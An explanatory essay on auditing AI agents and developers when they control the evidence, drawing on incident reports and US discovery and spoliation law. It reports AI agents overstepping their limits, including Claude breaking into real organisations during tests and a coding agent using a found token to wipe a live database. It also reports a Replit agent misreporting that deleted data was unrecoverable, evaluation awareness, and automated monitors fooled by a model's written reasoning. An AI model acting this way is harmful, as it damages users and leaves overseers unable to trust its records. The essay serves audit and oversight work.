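# Overseeing AI when the examined system or its developer controls the evidence

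## How evidence reaches an auditor, and who can change it on the way

An AI audit is an outside examination of how an AI system behaves, or of what it did on a particular occasion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of the most capable systems as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. The developer is the company that builds the system and usually stores its records. The examined party is the developer or the AI system, depending on whose conduct is in question. The auditor is anyone outside the examined party who must reach a conclusion from evidence about it, such as a specialist firm, a regulator, a court or a research group that tests models.

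Auditors seldom watch the conduct they judge. They work from records, most of which the examined party made. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, observe that the evidence behind an audit opinion usually comes from the system under audit, as logs and self-reports that the system, its provider or its host could have altered. Sometimes outsiders have no other evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude, the company's AI model, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests that were supposed to run offline. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its own files, and the two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed them.

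### An agent deletes a database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the data and the backups with a single call to the hosting company, Railway. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a deletion command. Railway's servers carried out the command, as they would have for any program with a valid token. Railway later recovered the data.

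Suppose a similar case in which the parties disagree. A customer asks a coding agent to repair a login fault in a test system. The agent comes across a token in an unrelated file, and minutes later the customer's live database is gone. The customer blames the agent. The developer says the customer had allowed the agent to delete things. An insurer sends an auditor, who wants to know what instructions the agent had, what information it had received when it issued the delete command, and whether it has done the same to other customers. The evidence on these questions passes through five steps: the event, its recording, storage, selection for the auditor, and the auditor's conclusion.

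### The event and the record of it

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident with an agent as a trajectory, a sequence of reasoning steps, calls to other programs, and reads and writes to the agent's memory. Parts of an incident may leave no trace. If one employee told another in person to give the agent full permissions, no computer has a record of the conversation. The computation inside the model that led from a login fault to a deletion is not text, and ordinary logging does not capture it.

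Some evidence comes from deliberate tests. The auditor might put the agent into a copy of the customer's system and see whether it deletes the database again, or the developer might offer the results of tests it ran before release. Such tests can be unrepresentative because the developer usually picks the environment and the permissions, and may leave out the stray token that made the accident possible, either on purpose or by oversight. Such oversights are fairly common. In a September 2026 follow-up to its report on the break-ins, Anthropic wrote that it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended bounds. The AI system can also make a test misleading if it recognises that it is, or may be, under test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

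Next comes the making of the record. A log is an automatic record of what a system received, did and returned. A transcript is the readable record of one conversation or one run, with the system's use of tools and any visible reasoning. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator of an agent would want from such records:

- the developer's standing instructions to the model and the user's requests;
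- outside material that the agent took in, such as web pages and replies from other programs;
- the model's reasoning text, its planned actions and its final outputs;
- separate logs for the scaffolding, which is the code that passes material between the model, the user and the tools;
- timestamps and identifiers, including the exact version of the model.

The developer decides how much of an agent's activity its software records. The law gives it considerable discretion. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the European Union's logging rules for AI don't require specific fields for tool calls or writes to memory. A developer that logs only the conversation will have a record of the customer's request and the agent's report of success, but not of the command the agent ran in between.

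A record can also be false when it is first written. At that stage the AI system matters more than the developer, because it writes much of the text. The auditor of the deleted database should separate two kinds of entry. The scaffolding automatically recorded the time, the command the agent sent and the token it used, and the auditor can check these details against the host's own record of incoming requests. The model wrote the other kind of entry, such as "This volume belongs to the test system, so it is safe to remove." This may or may not be an accurate account of why the agent acted, and no outside party has a record of the reasons to check it against. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

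Explanations that a model writes afterwards are weaker still. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to account for itself, it produced what Crane called a written confession, which the ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, quoted: "I guessed instead of verifying." The confession was new text generated in answer to a question, and it may or may not describe what went on in the model at the time. In an earlier case, which Fortune (2025) reported, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database and then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin recovered it anyway. Anyone who had relied on the agent's word would have recorded a permanent loss that never occurred. Anthropic's own first report attributed the break-ins to Claude's belief that it was inside a simulation. The company later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims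 based only on what Claude said it believed.

### Storage and selection

Records have to survive until someone asks for them. Most losses at this stage can happen without bad intent, because developers routinely delete old data to save money and protect privacy. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default. In the example, the log of the deletion probably survives, since the customer complained the same day. The auditor's question about other customers is harder to answer, because if the agent wiped someone's unused database four months ago and nobody complained, a developer with a 30-day rule has already deleted the evidence.

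A developer can deliberately delete or rewrite records. An AI system can also cause losses if it has permission to write to where the records are stored. Suppose the agent kept its detailed log on the same disk volume as the database. The command that destroyed the customer's data would then also have destroyed part of the record of that command, without any plan to conceal it. Ghanem and Al-Bander separate these possibilities by asking who could have changed a record without detection. Nothing protects an agent's own narrative from being changed, even by the agent. A log that the provider controls is safe from the agent, but the provider or the host can still alter it.

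Next, someone chooses what the auditor sees. This is usually the developer, which knows what records exist and where they are. It may filter the records, handing over some and withholding others, or redact them, removing passages before sharing a document. Much of this is legitimate. The transcript of the deletion may contain passwords and the names of the customer's clients, and Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs for routine incident reports, with fuller versions for investigators. But the auditor cannot tell whether a redaction covers a client's telephone number or the line in which the agent noted that the database was live.

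A developer that selects evidence honestly can still miss some of it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, but it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Assembling transcripts for review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, led staff to that set only in August, and it contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

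AI systems did much of this selecting. The first search relied on AI agents, and in the wider one Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial filter had flagged. So an AI system can distort the selection too, even when it did not write the record, simply by overlooking what a related system overlooked. Ghanem and Al-Bander put this in terms of probability. Let the examined system and an AI reviewer each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is then

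*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If the model and its reviewer each have a one in ten chance (*p*) of missing the fault, and their misses are uncorrelated, both will miss it one time in a hundred. If their misses are perfectly correlated, both will miss it one time in ten, and the reviewer adds nothing. Models from one family probably fall somewhere in between, though we can't tell where from the formula. This is why a developer's assurance that "we had our model check" is weaker evidence than it sounds.

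### The conclusion

At the last step, the auditor has to draw a conclusion from the evidence and can infer too much. In the database case, the most likely mistake is to treat "the files contain no other deletions" as "there were no other deletions". Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how far they depend on the company's own information. At the lower levels the auditor relies on it heavily, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out material deception by the company. As of January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. An auditor of the deleted database would therefore have to qualify any findings with a phrase such as "on the records supplied".

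Brundage and colleagues report that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information, so a sound finding may come out late, narrowed or not at all. The AI system can also influence findings through what it writes, because both human readers and software can easily accept a fluent explanation in a transcript as the correct one. When Anthropic tested new automated monitors on the transcripts of the break-ins, the monitors missed one break-in because they accepted the model's written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

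### Unaltered and still misleading

Integrity and completeness are easy to confuse. A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was made, and a set of records is complete if nothing relevant is missing from it. A log can therefore have integrity and still be incomplete.

Suppose the developer gives the insurer's auditor the log of the session in which the deletion took place. Each entry carries a digest, a short code computed from the content, which no longer matches if anyone changes the content, and all the digests match. The log contains the request to repair the login fault, the agent's discovery of the token and the deletion command. On this evidence, the agent went far beyond its instructions. But a week earlier, in another session, an employee of the customer had typed that the agent could remove any volume it judged unused, and the agent's memory had kept the permission.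 With that session added, the customer shares the blame. Then the host produces its own records, which include a reply sent to the agent seconds before the command, with the volume labelled "production". The agent's software had saved only the first part of that reply. Nobody altered any of these records, but the full reply shifts blame back towards the agent.

Replies can be cut short in practice. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that if software cuts off a response at a size limit, the digest of what remains is correct but is evidence only about that first part. They cite a verification provider's measurements of 3,413 public web addresses. The provider had to exclude 82 of them because the reading might have been partial, and 74 of those had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the instrument's limit.

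They propose attaching a declaration to every record the audit relies on. It states whether the observation finished, what population the record came from, and what the selection left out and why. Without a declaration, the record supports conclusions only about what it directly covers. With one, the auditor of the database would at least learn that the log covered one session out of several. But the declaration still comes from the examined party, so the auditor needs evidence from another source to test it. For example, if the host counted seven requests made with that token and the agent's log contains five, the auditor can tell that two are missing, which inspecting the five would not have revealed.

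Hosts and customers have their own interests, so their records need checking too. Crane said the backups were gone, but according to Abdelwahab, the command had only made them look unavailable on the customer's screen.

How complete the records must be also depends on the auditor's question. A few log lines are enough to establish which command deleted the database. To learn how often the agent deletes databases, the auditor needs all the sessions, or a fair sample drawn from a full list of them.

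### Why the developer and the AI system need separate treatment

Courts and financial auditors have long dealt with examined parties who hold the evidence. In the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side can compel the other to hand over relevant evidence. If a party loses, destroys or alters evidence it had a duty to preserve, the court can impose penalties called spoliation sanctions. Professional auditing standards rank evidence partly by its source, so a bank's letter about a balance counts for more than the client's statement of it.

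The first two of these tools depend on someone who can owe a duty and be penalized for breaking it. They can work on a developer, which has money to lose, managers who can testify under oath, and lawyers to warn it what will happen if the logs disappear. An AI system may write much of the record, but it has no legal duty to keep that record truthful, and nobody can sue or fine it. A fine on the developer affects the system only if the developer responds by changing the system's training or permissions, and that comes too late to affect the transcript in dispute.

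Either the agent or its developer can make the evidence misleading without the other doing so. A developer may promptly hand over every transcript it holds, unredacted, and the agent's account of a deletion in those transcripts may still be wrong. Punishing the developer for concealment would then make no sense, since it concealed nothing. The agent's log may also be accurate while the developer withholds the unfavorable parts. An order to produce documents helps when the developer is withholding records, but not when the agent's account is wrong. Checking that account requires evidence the agent could not write to, such as the host's list of requests.

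Distinguishing the system from its developer does not excuse the developer for what the system does to the evidence. If the agent erased its own log, somebody had given it permission to do so, and the auditor should ask who. Even if the agent caused the loss, a court can ask the developer whether it had a duty to keep a second copy out of the agent's reach.

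## How courts make a party hand over evidence it controls

If the customer whose database the agent deleted sues the developer in a US federal court, the customer can use discovery to demand records that the insurer's auditor could only request, including records that damage the developer's case. Rules 26 to 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern discovery, and the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reprints them with the December 2025 amendments.

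### From request to sworn answer

Each side must first disclose the documents it may use to support its own case, without waiting for a request. To get documents the developer wouldn't use to support its case, the customer sends a request under Rule 34, which lets it inspect, copy, test or sample documents and electronic data in the developer's "possession, custody, or control". The request must describe each category of material "with reasonable particularity", which favors customers who already know what exists. A customer who asks only for transcripts may never see the separate logs that the agent's scaffolding produced.

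Rule 26(b)(1) limits requests to unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The log of the deletion would easily qualify. Four months of logs from every other customer would be harder to get. They are relevant if the customer argues that the developer knew its agent tended to delete things, but the developer would object to the cost and to exposing other customers' data. A judge might settle on the sessions in which the agent sent a delete command. The same tests apply to AI records. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025) describes a ruling in the OpenAI copyright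 litigation that applied them to prompts and outputs.

The developer has 30 days to respond in writing. If it objects, it must state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer must sign the response. The signature certifies that the lawyer, after a reasonable inquiry, believes the response is consistent with the rules and has no improper purpose. The lawyer must certify that initial disclosures are "complete and correct", but the rule doesn't use those words for responses to document requests. Other rules partly make up for this weaker certification. A party that learns its response was materially incomplete must correct it, and a court must treat an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer.

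The customer can also question the developer as a company. The developer must answer written questions in writing and under oath. For oral testimony under Rule 30(b)(6), the customer lists topics, such as how long the developer keeps agent logs and who can delete them, and the developer names one or more people to testify on its behalf. They must testify about whatever the company knows or could reasonably find out, whereas an ordinary employee could truthfully say they don't know what is in another team's files. Buchert and Vandiver, in *The Road to (Hopefully) Smoother Corporate Representative Depositions*, add that preparing a company's representative may involve reviewing documents and speaking with former employees.

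The company still chooses the witness. Strong opposition led the rulemakers to drop a proposal to make companies discuss the choice with the other side, according to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2019). The committee's note on the eventual amendment mentions both poorly prepared witnesses and overlong, ambiguous lists of topics. The U.S. Court of International Trade repeated that note when it changed its own rule.

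If the developer refuses or stalls, the customer can file a motion to compel under Rule 37 after trying to resolve the matter without the court. The losing side normally pays the other's costs for the motion. If the judge grants the motion and the developer disobeys the order, the judge may treat disputed facts as proven, bar the developer from presenting evidence, enter judgment against it or hold it in contempt. Separate provisions cover evidence that no longer exists.

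### The holder does the searching

The customer's lawyers normally don't search the developer's systems at any point in this sequence. The developer's staff and lawyers decide which systems and whose files to search, what terms to use, and which results answer the request. The practical reason is that they know where things are. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) discusses lawsuits over MiDAS, a program Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. In one of them, the court held that whoever controlled the data had the main duty to propose whose files to search and with what terms. But the party doing the search has an interest in what it finds, so the rules provide several ways to check its work.

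A privilege log lists the documents that a party is withholding because they are, for example, confidential advice from its lawyers. Rule 26(b)(5)(A) requires the party to describe such documents well enough for the other side to assess the claim of privilege. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that the rules do not strictly require a log, though in practice parties comply by providing one. Logs have often arrived too late to be useful. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that parties must now settle the timing and method of logging in their discovery plan, under amendments that took effect on 1 December 2025 (Supreme Court of the United States, 2025). A log covers only documents that the party found and considered relevant, so it would omit a transcript that the developer's reviewers wrongly marked irrelevant.

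Depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial, can uncover some of the information missing from a log. For example, an engineer might mention that the agent's tool calls go to a second storage system, and the customer can then request those records. In the Michigan case, after the unemployment agency disclosed that several contractors' mailboxes were gone, the court ordered a deposition on when and how that had happened and whether the mailboxes could be recovered.

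If material is too sensitive to hand over, a court can order a supervised inspection, in which the requester's expert examines the source code or data on the holder's premises or on a machine the holder controls. In one criminal case, the court found that a software company's proposed terms made a meaningful review impossible. The company would let a defense expert see its code only under video surveillance, with handwritten notes, no internet and an automatic $1 million liability.

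The most far-reaching order is for a forensic examination, in which a neutral specialist usually copies a drive or server, looks for deleted files, altered timestamps and signs of wiping, and passes on only what is relevant. Courts don't order this routinely, because it exposes much unrelated material. The requester generally needs some reason to distrust the ordinary search, such as an email that one side has and the other failed to produce.

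### Estimating what a search missed

In large cases the reviewers rely on technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions on some of the documents and ranks the rest. Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, describe its aim as finding as much relevant information as possible with reasonable effort. The usual measure of success is recall, the share of relevant documents the search found. To estimate recall, someone has to check documents the search excluded.

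An elusion test does this by sampling the discarded documents. Relativity's *Project Validation statistics*, part of a manual for review software, defines the elusion rate as the percentage of relevant documents among the unreviewed, low-ranking ones in the sample. Say a developer collects 1,000,000 documents and produces 50,000, of which 40,000 are relevant. It then draws 2,000 at random from the 950,000 it discarded, and reviewers find 10 relevant ones:

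- elusion rate: 10 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5%
- relevant documents missed: 0.5% × 950,000 = 4,750
- recall: 40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 4,750) ≈ 89%

Ten relevant documents are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2,600 missed documents to about 8,700, so recall could be anywhere from 82% to 94%. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives a smaller example in which 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 put recall between 83% and 99%.

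The result also depends on the reviewers' judgment. If they overlooked half the relevant documents in the sample, the true figure is 20 rather than 10, and recall drops to 81%. Another article from ACEDS warns that sampling only the discard pile can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents reviewers already marked relevant or irrelevant. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* describes a version that samples from the whole collection, and notes that government regulators often ask for the recall estimate.

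No version of the test can detect documents that nobody collected. If another 20,000 relevant messages sit on a server that the developer never searched, true recall is about 62%, but the elusion test still gives 89%. Something like this seems to have happened in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors who allege that Meta used their books to train its Llama models. As Cen and colleagues recount from the plaintiffs' filings, Meta's representative testified that the company had been unable to find evidence of what it had downloaded, and a former employee's download logs later turned up. The plaintiffs learned of two internal databases about training data only through a hyperlink in a document Meta produced. In November 2025 the court allowed further discovery.

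Elusion tests would also be a poor way to check an AI developer's search for rare incidents. When Anthropic searched its files for break-ins, an initial filter excluded roughly 472 million transcripts. If a reviewer read 2,000 of those at random and found no break-in, the upper 95% bound on the number missed would still be about 700,000. Lowering that bound to 100 would require reading about 14 million transcripts. In a lawsuit, missing a tenth of the relevant emails is usually tolerable because they probably resemble the ones found, but an auditor who wants to know whether an agent has *ever* broken into a real company can't rely on that resemblance.

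### The Catch-22

All these tools work best for someone who can already explain why a record matters. Cen and colleagues studied disputes over AI and older automated systems in which the requester often couldn't explain this. They began with cases they knew, a casebook and news reports, followed the citations, and used AI-assisted legal search to look for hard-to-find disputes in court dockets. They selected thirteen cases or groups of cases and coded them for ten recurring arguments. Because the sample isn't random, it is better evidence of how access fails than of how often it fails.

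Some of the arguments deny that the requester needs the evidence:

- A general description of the method is enough. A Houston school district defended its secret formula for rating teachers this way, and lost on the point.
- The developer's own experts or validation studies are enough. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a secret risk score at sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016), partly because of studies done elsewhere.
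- The system played no real part in the decision. Canada's immigration department described its Chinook software as a way of displaying applications, and a court then declined to order production of the spreadsheets it had created for officers.

Other codes concern the holder's side: the material is a trade secret, it contains other people's private data, producing it would cost too much, a substitute would be enough, or the holder had no duty to keep it. The two remaining codes record reasons requesters gave for wanting more. One is that the same output may have several explanations, only some of them unlawful. The other is that an outsider without access to a system cannot measure how well it performs on the relevant group of people.

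When a court accepts the arguments about need, the requester faces what Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22". The requester must show that the evidence matters before getting access, but needs access to show this. The customer with the deleted database wants other customers' logs to prove that the developer knew of the danger. The developer replies that the customer has no evidence of other deletions, but any such evidence is in the logs. Cen and colleagues call the wider condition the "privatization of proof".

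Sometimes a plaintiff can reach discovery with a clue from outside the company. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday over its applicant-screening tools, had received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. The court took the speed and pattern of his rejections as a plausible sign of automated screening and let the discrimination claims proceed to discovery.

A challenger who gets the files is still at a disadvantage. Cen and colleagues identify seven things that the developer or user of a system typically has and the challenger lacks: the model, the data, the documentation, the logs of its use, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. They think the last three get too little attention. The customer in the database case might obtain the agent's complete logs but have nobody who can interpret them, or no copy of the hosting environment in which to rerun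 the session.

They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A challenger who can't inspect the model's internals may learn as much from good documentation and enough computing power to test the system thoroughly. This lets the parties bargain where each would otherwise insist on all or nothing. But substitution has limits. Workday offered training data for a part of its tool, while Mobley's lawyers needed to know which applicants the tool had rejected. Testing the agent today also can't replace the log of what it did on the day the database disappeared.

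### Two courts and one DNA program

TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, analyzes DNA samples that contain material from several people and estimates how strongly they point to a suspect. Defendants have repeatedly asked for its source code. The civil rules above don't govern these criminal cases, but the argument over access is much the same.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose a program's code. The court saw no sufficient need for the code because the defense expert had shown an understanding of the program's method, which patents and published articles described. The court also relied on validation studies and expert testimony, much of which came from the program's developer, Mark Perlin, who had a financial interest in the program.

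A New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It noted that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies overall. The version of TrueAllele in the case was also newer than all the studies the state cited. More fundamentally, no one can tell from a description of a method whether the code carries it out correctly. The court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it.

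To illustrate the danger, the defense in *Pickett* cited an audit of the source code of FST, another DNA program based on the same method. The audit had found that FST silently left out certain genetic locations, which could overstate the case against a defendant. Neither the documentation nor earlier validation had revealed this. The auditors had the code only because a federal judge had ordered its release in a different case, so the defense escaped the Catch-22 with evidence that an earlier disclosure order had made available.

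*Pickett* is the exception. Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties fought over source code, and courts declined to compel disclosure in 21. The legal test for scientific evidence made little apparent difference. State courts refused in 12 of 13 cases under the *Frye* standard, which is based on whether experts generally accept a method, and in all three cases under *Daubert*, which also considers whether the method can be tested. The three orders for disclosure are among the more recent decisions, and all involved arguments about errors found in comparable software. This may be the start of a trend, but three cases are weak evidence of one.

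### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Trade secrecy is a serious objection when the requester is a competitor or might leak the material. But Rule 26(c) lets a judge limit how a trade secret is revealed, for instance only to named experts who may not copy it. Secrecy is therefore usually a better reason to restrict disclosure than to refuse it. In the Houston case, however, the teachers won without learning how the formula had scored them. The court left the formula secret and reasoned that the proper remedy was to stop the school district from using it to make high-stakes employment decisions.

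Disclosure often threatens the privacy of people outside the lawsuit. Other customers of the coding agent, for example, never agreed to let a stranger's lawyers read their sessions. Removing names, sampling and restricting access all reduce the harm but weaken the evidence somewhat. In the Michigan case, the agency cited confidentiality laws to withhold claimants' files and a list of about 44,000 people the program had affected. Its software had accused these same people of fraud. The court ordered the agency to produce the records.

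Cost is the hardest objection for an outsider to assess, because the estimate comes from the party that wants to refuse. Michigan's agency estimated that reviewing contractors' emails for privilege would cost $1.5 million. It proposed to produce claimants' records by opening them screen by screen, printing each page and scanning it. Opposing lawyers replied that a single database query would be enough. The judge wouldn't decide the technical question without hearing from both sides' IT staff, but rejected the cost estimates as a ground for withholding the records. Cost can still be a valid objection, because producing every log of a popular AI system could cost more than the claim is worth. The proportionality rule exists to prevent such orders.

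Discovery cannot produce evidence that was never created. In an Idaho case about software that set care budgets for disabled people, the court obtained almost everything, including the formula's weights, and then learned that the state had never tested the tool for accuracy or bias. In Mobley v. Workday, Workday told the court that it had no evaluation data on its matching tool because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The court accepted this, although Mobley's lawyers pointed to a company fact sheet that mentioned statistical tests for bias. Cen and colleagues worry that such rulings reward companies for not testing.

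### A proposed test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for these disputes. The judge first compares what each side has in the seven categories. The request fails if the requester can already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the holder has.

The judge then sets a baseline, the least access that would let the requester reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if

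benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access.

"Benefit" here is roughly what the requester would have to spend to get equivalent access another way, and "risk" is the holder's possible loss multiplied by its probability. For the database case, the baseline might be permission to run the same version of the agent in a copy of the customer's system, with a benefit of, say, $200,000 and a risk of $50,000, a ratio of 4. Anonymized logs of other deletions, with a benefit of $500,000 and a risk of $100,000, pass because their ratio of 5 is above the baseline. The model's weights might have a benefit of $50 million to the customer but a risk of $100 million to the developer, so that request fails with a ratio of 0.5.

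Finally, the developer may offer an alternative, such as a neutral expert or a secure test environment, if the alternative serves the requester's purpose equally well and has at least as good a ratio. The developer may even accept an adverse inference to keep the material secret, which lets the court assume that the evidence would have hurt the developer's case.

The baseline is the most useful part of the proposal because it guarantees some access to anyone with a recognized legal claim. The numbers are more doubtful, since the developer would estimate its own risk and has a strong incentive to overstate it. Some of the Catch-22 also remains, because the judge must first decide whether the requester could prove the claim with the developer's evidence, which is hard to do without seeing that evidence.

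### An evaluator without a court

An outside group that tests an AI system by agreement with its developer has none of these powers, except any the agreement provides. If the developer declines to share the logs of other deletions, the evaluator can only complain, publish the refusal if its contract allows, or withdraw. Developers vary in how much access they grant, but they grant it voluntarily.

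The people who answer an evaluator's questions are also not under oath. An engineer who says in a meeting "that's all the transcripts we have" may be guessing, and ordinarily faces no penalty for failing to check. In a lawsuit, a representative who testifies for a company under Rule 30(b)(6) has to find out what the company knows first, and can be confronted later with a document that contradicts the testimony. The evaluator also has no judge who can read a paragraph the developer blacked out as a trade secret and decide in private whether the claim is justified.

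Evaluators have some advantages over litigants. They don't need to wait for an injury and a lawsuit, and they can create evidence by running new tests, which was missing in Idaho. An insurer could also write parts of discovery into its policy: a right to specified logs, a list of everything withheld and why, a signed statement from a named employee about where the developer searched, and an arbitrator for disputes. But it would have to negotiate those terms while the records still existed, and the developer could refuse them.

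## What courts infer when evidence has been lost or destroyed

Discovery cannot recover a record that its holder has destroyed, so courts have had to decide what they may assume about its contents. An early case is *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. An apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh it, and the goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence. The boy refused the money, got back the empty socket, and sued. The Chief Justice told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the finest quality, they should "presume the strongest against him" and value it as one of the best.

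Lawyers associate the case with a Latin maxim under which a court presumes everything against someone who destroys evidence, but the jury's presumption was more limited. The goldsmith could have avoided it by producing the jewel, and the tradesmen who testified about its value considered only stones that would fit the socket. In the dispute over the deleted database, the host's list of seven requests would limit the presumption as the socket did. Without the agent's log, a court could assume the worst about those seven requests, but it would have no grounds for assuming there was an eighth.

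The modern version is the adverse inference. In American jury trials, the judge instructs the jury that it may, or must, assume the missing evidence was damaging. The goldsmith's shop had obviously had the stones, but a developer with missing logs may have deleted them months before anyone asked, for reasons unconnected with the dispute. Most of the modern law deals with that difference.

### When the duty to preserve begins

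Losing a record is a legal wrong only for someone who had a duty to keep it. The leading American account of that duty comes from a sex discrimination suit by Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, against the bank UBS. She said her proof was in emails stored only on the bank's computers, and when the parties began restoring backup tapes, they found more than six missing. The trial judge, Scheindlin (2003), held in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* that the duty begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation.

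The duty to preserve evidence can begin well before anyone files a complaint. Zubulake went to the federal employment commission in August 2001, but Scheindlin found that the bank's duty began in April. By then colleagues were labeling emails about her as privileged without copying in a lawyer, and her supervisor admitted that a lawsuit had been in the back of his head. One or two employees' worry about a lawsuit wouldn't normally oblige a whole firm to preserve evidence, but almost everyone who worked with Zubulake had seen the possibility.

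Once the duty begins, the company must suspend routine deletion of relevant material and issue a litigation hold, an instruction to keep it. The company must keep one copy of each relevant document written by or for the "key players", and it may choose how. It doesn't have to keep every email and tape. Scheindlin thought that requiring this would cripple large companies that are nearly always in some lawsuit. The company can continue recycling backup tapes that exist only for disaster recovery, unless it knows which tapes hold a key player's documents and has those documents nowhere else.

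UBS's lawyers had told employees to keep relevant documents, but some of them deleted emails anyway. Mondaq's *What we have here is a failure to communicate…* describes a further 2004 ruling in which Scheindlin held that lawyers must take "affirmative steps" to make sure the client complies. New York Legal Ethics' *Duty to Preserve E-Data When Litigation Threatens* recounts that the lawyers never asked one employee what she meant by saying she "archived" her data, and never told another, who was closely involved in Zubulake's dismissal, about the instruction.

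An AI developer's litigation hold has to stop automatic deletion as well as deletion by employees. In the database case, the developer could reasonably expect a lawsuit once the customer complained. An email telling engineers to keep everything about the incident would not stop a program that erases agent logs after 30 days. Someone has to find and change the deletion setting, then do the same for the scaffolding's separate logs and any copies held by an outside storage provider.

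### Rule 37(e) as a series of questions

Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) has governed what happens when electronic records are lost. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, goes through the rule clause by clause. The questions below restate the rule.

| What the court asks | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the party have a duty to keep the data when they disappeared? | No remedy | Continue |
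| Did the loss occur because the party failed to take reasonable steps? | No remedy | Continue |
| Is it impossible to restore or replace the data through more discovery? | No remedy | Continue |
| Did the loss prejudice the other side? | No curative measures | Measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" |
| Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data? | No severe sanctions | The court may presume the data unfavorable, give an adverse inference instruction, dismiss the case or enter default judgment |

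The rule creates no new duty to preserve evidence, so the test is still whether the party should have anticipated litigation. A separate legal obligation to keep a record doesn't by itself create a duty to preserve it for litigation, although a party that knew of such an obligation and usually met it will have trouble explaining why it made an exception. Some statutes also create their own presumptions about evidence that a company fails to produce.

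Courts judge objectively whether a party took reasonable steps to preserve evidence, and they don't expect perfection. They consider the party's resources and experience with lawsuits, and they don't blame it for losses outside its control, such as those caused by a flood. But in a slip-and-fall case from shortly before the rule took effect, a supermarket that had lost its video argued that the world isn't perfect and employees don't always follow policy. The Nevada court rejected this argument because the store had learned ten days after the accident that the customer had a lawyer.

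A party remains responsible for data it controls even when an outside provider stores it. In one earlier case, a court sanctioned a party that had stopped paying the company storing its files, after which the company deleted them. A developer is in much the same position if it keeps agent logs on rented servers and has a contractual right to retrieve them.

If the information survives elsewhere, the rule gives no remedy, even against someone who tried to destroy it. The *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* calls this person the intentional but incompetent spoliator. A court can still punish the attempt on other grounds, such as breaking a discovery order or giving a false answer about the data.

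Prejudice is difficult to assess because nobody can read the missing record. The rule doesn't say who must prove prejudice. The Eastern District of Michigan, a federal trial court, noted in 2026 that the judge has discretion over how to assess it. Courts have looked at how central the evidence was and whether the loss happened during the lawsuit. If they find prejudice, the available measures are stronger than the word "cure" suggests. A judge can let both sides present evidence about the loss, bar the party that lost the data from arguing certain points, or treat specified facts as established.

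The severe sanctions require intent but not prejudice. In *Adler v. Sonotec US Inc* (2025), the Eastern District of New York accordingly treated intent as a step that a court considers whether or not the loss harmed anyone. A court that finds intent may still decline to impose the severe sanctions, and the rule-makers advised against them when the information was unimportant or a milder measure would be enough.

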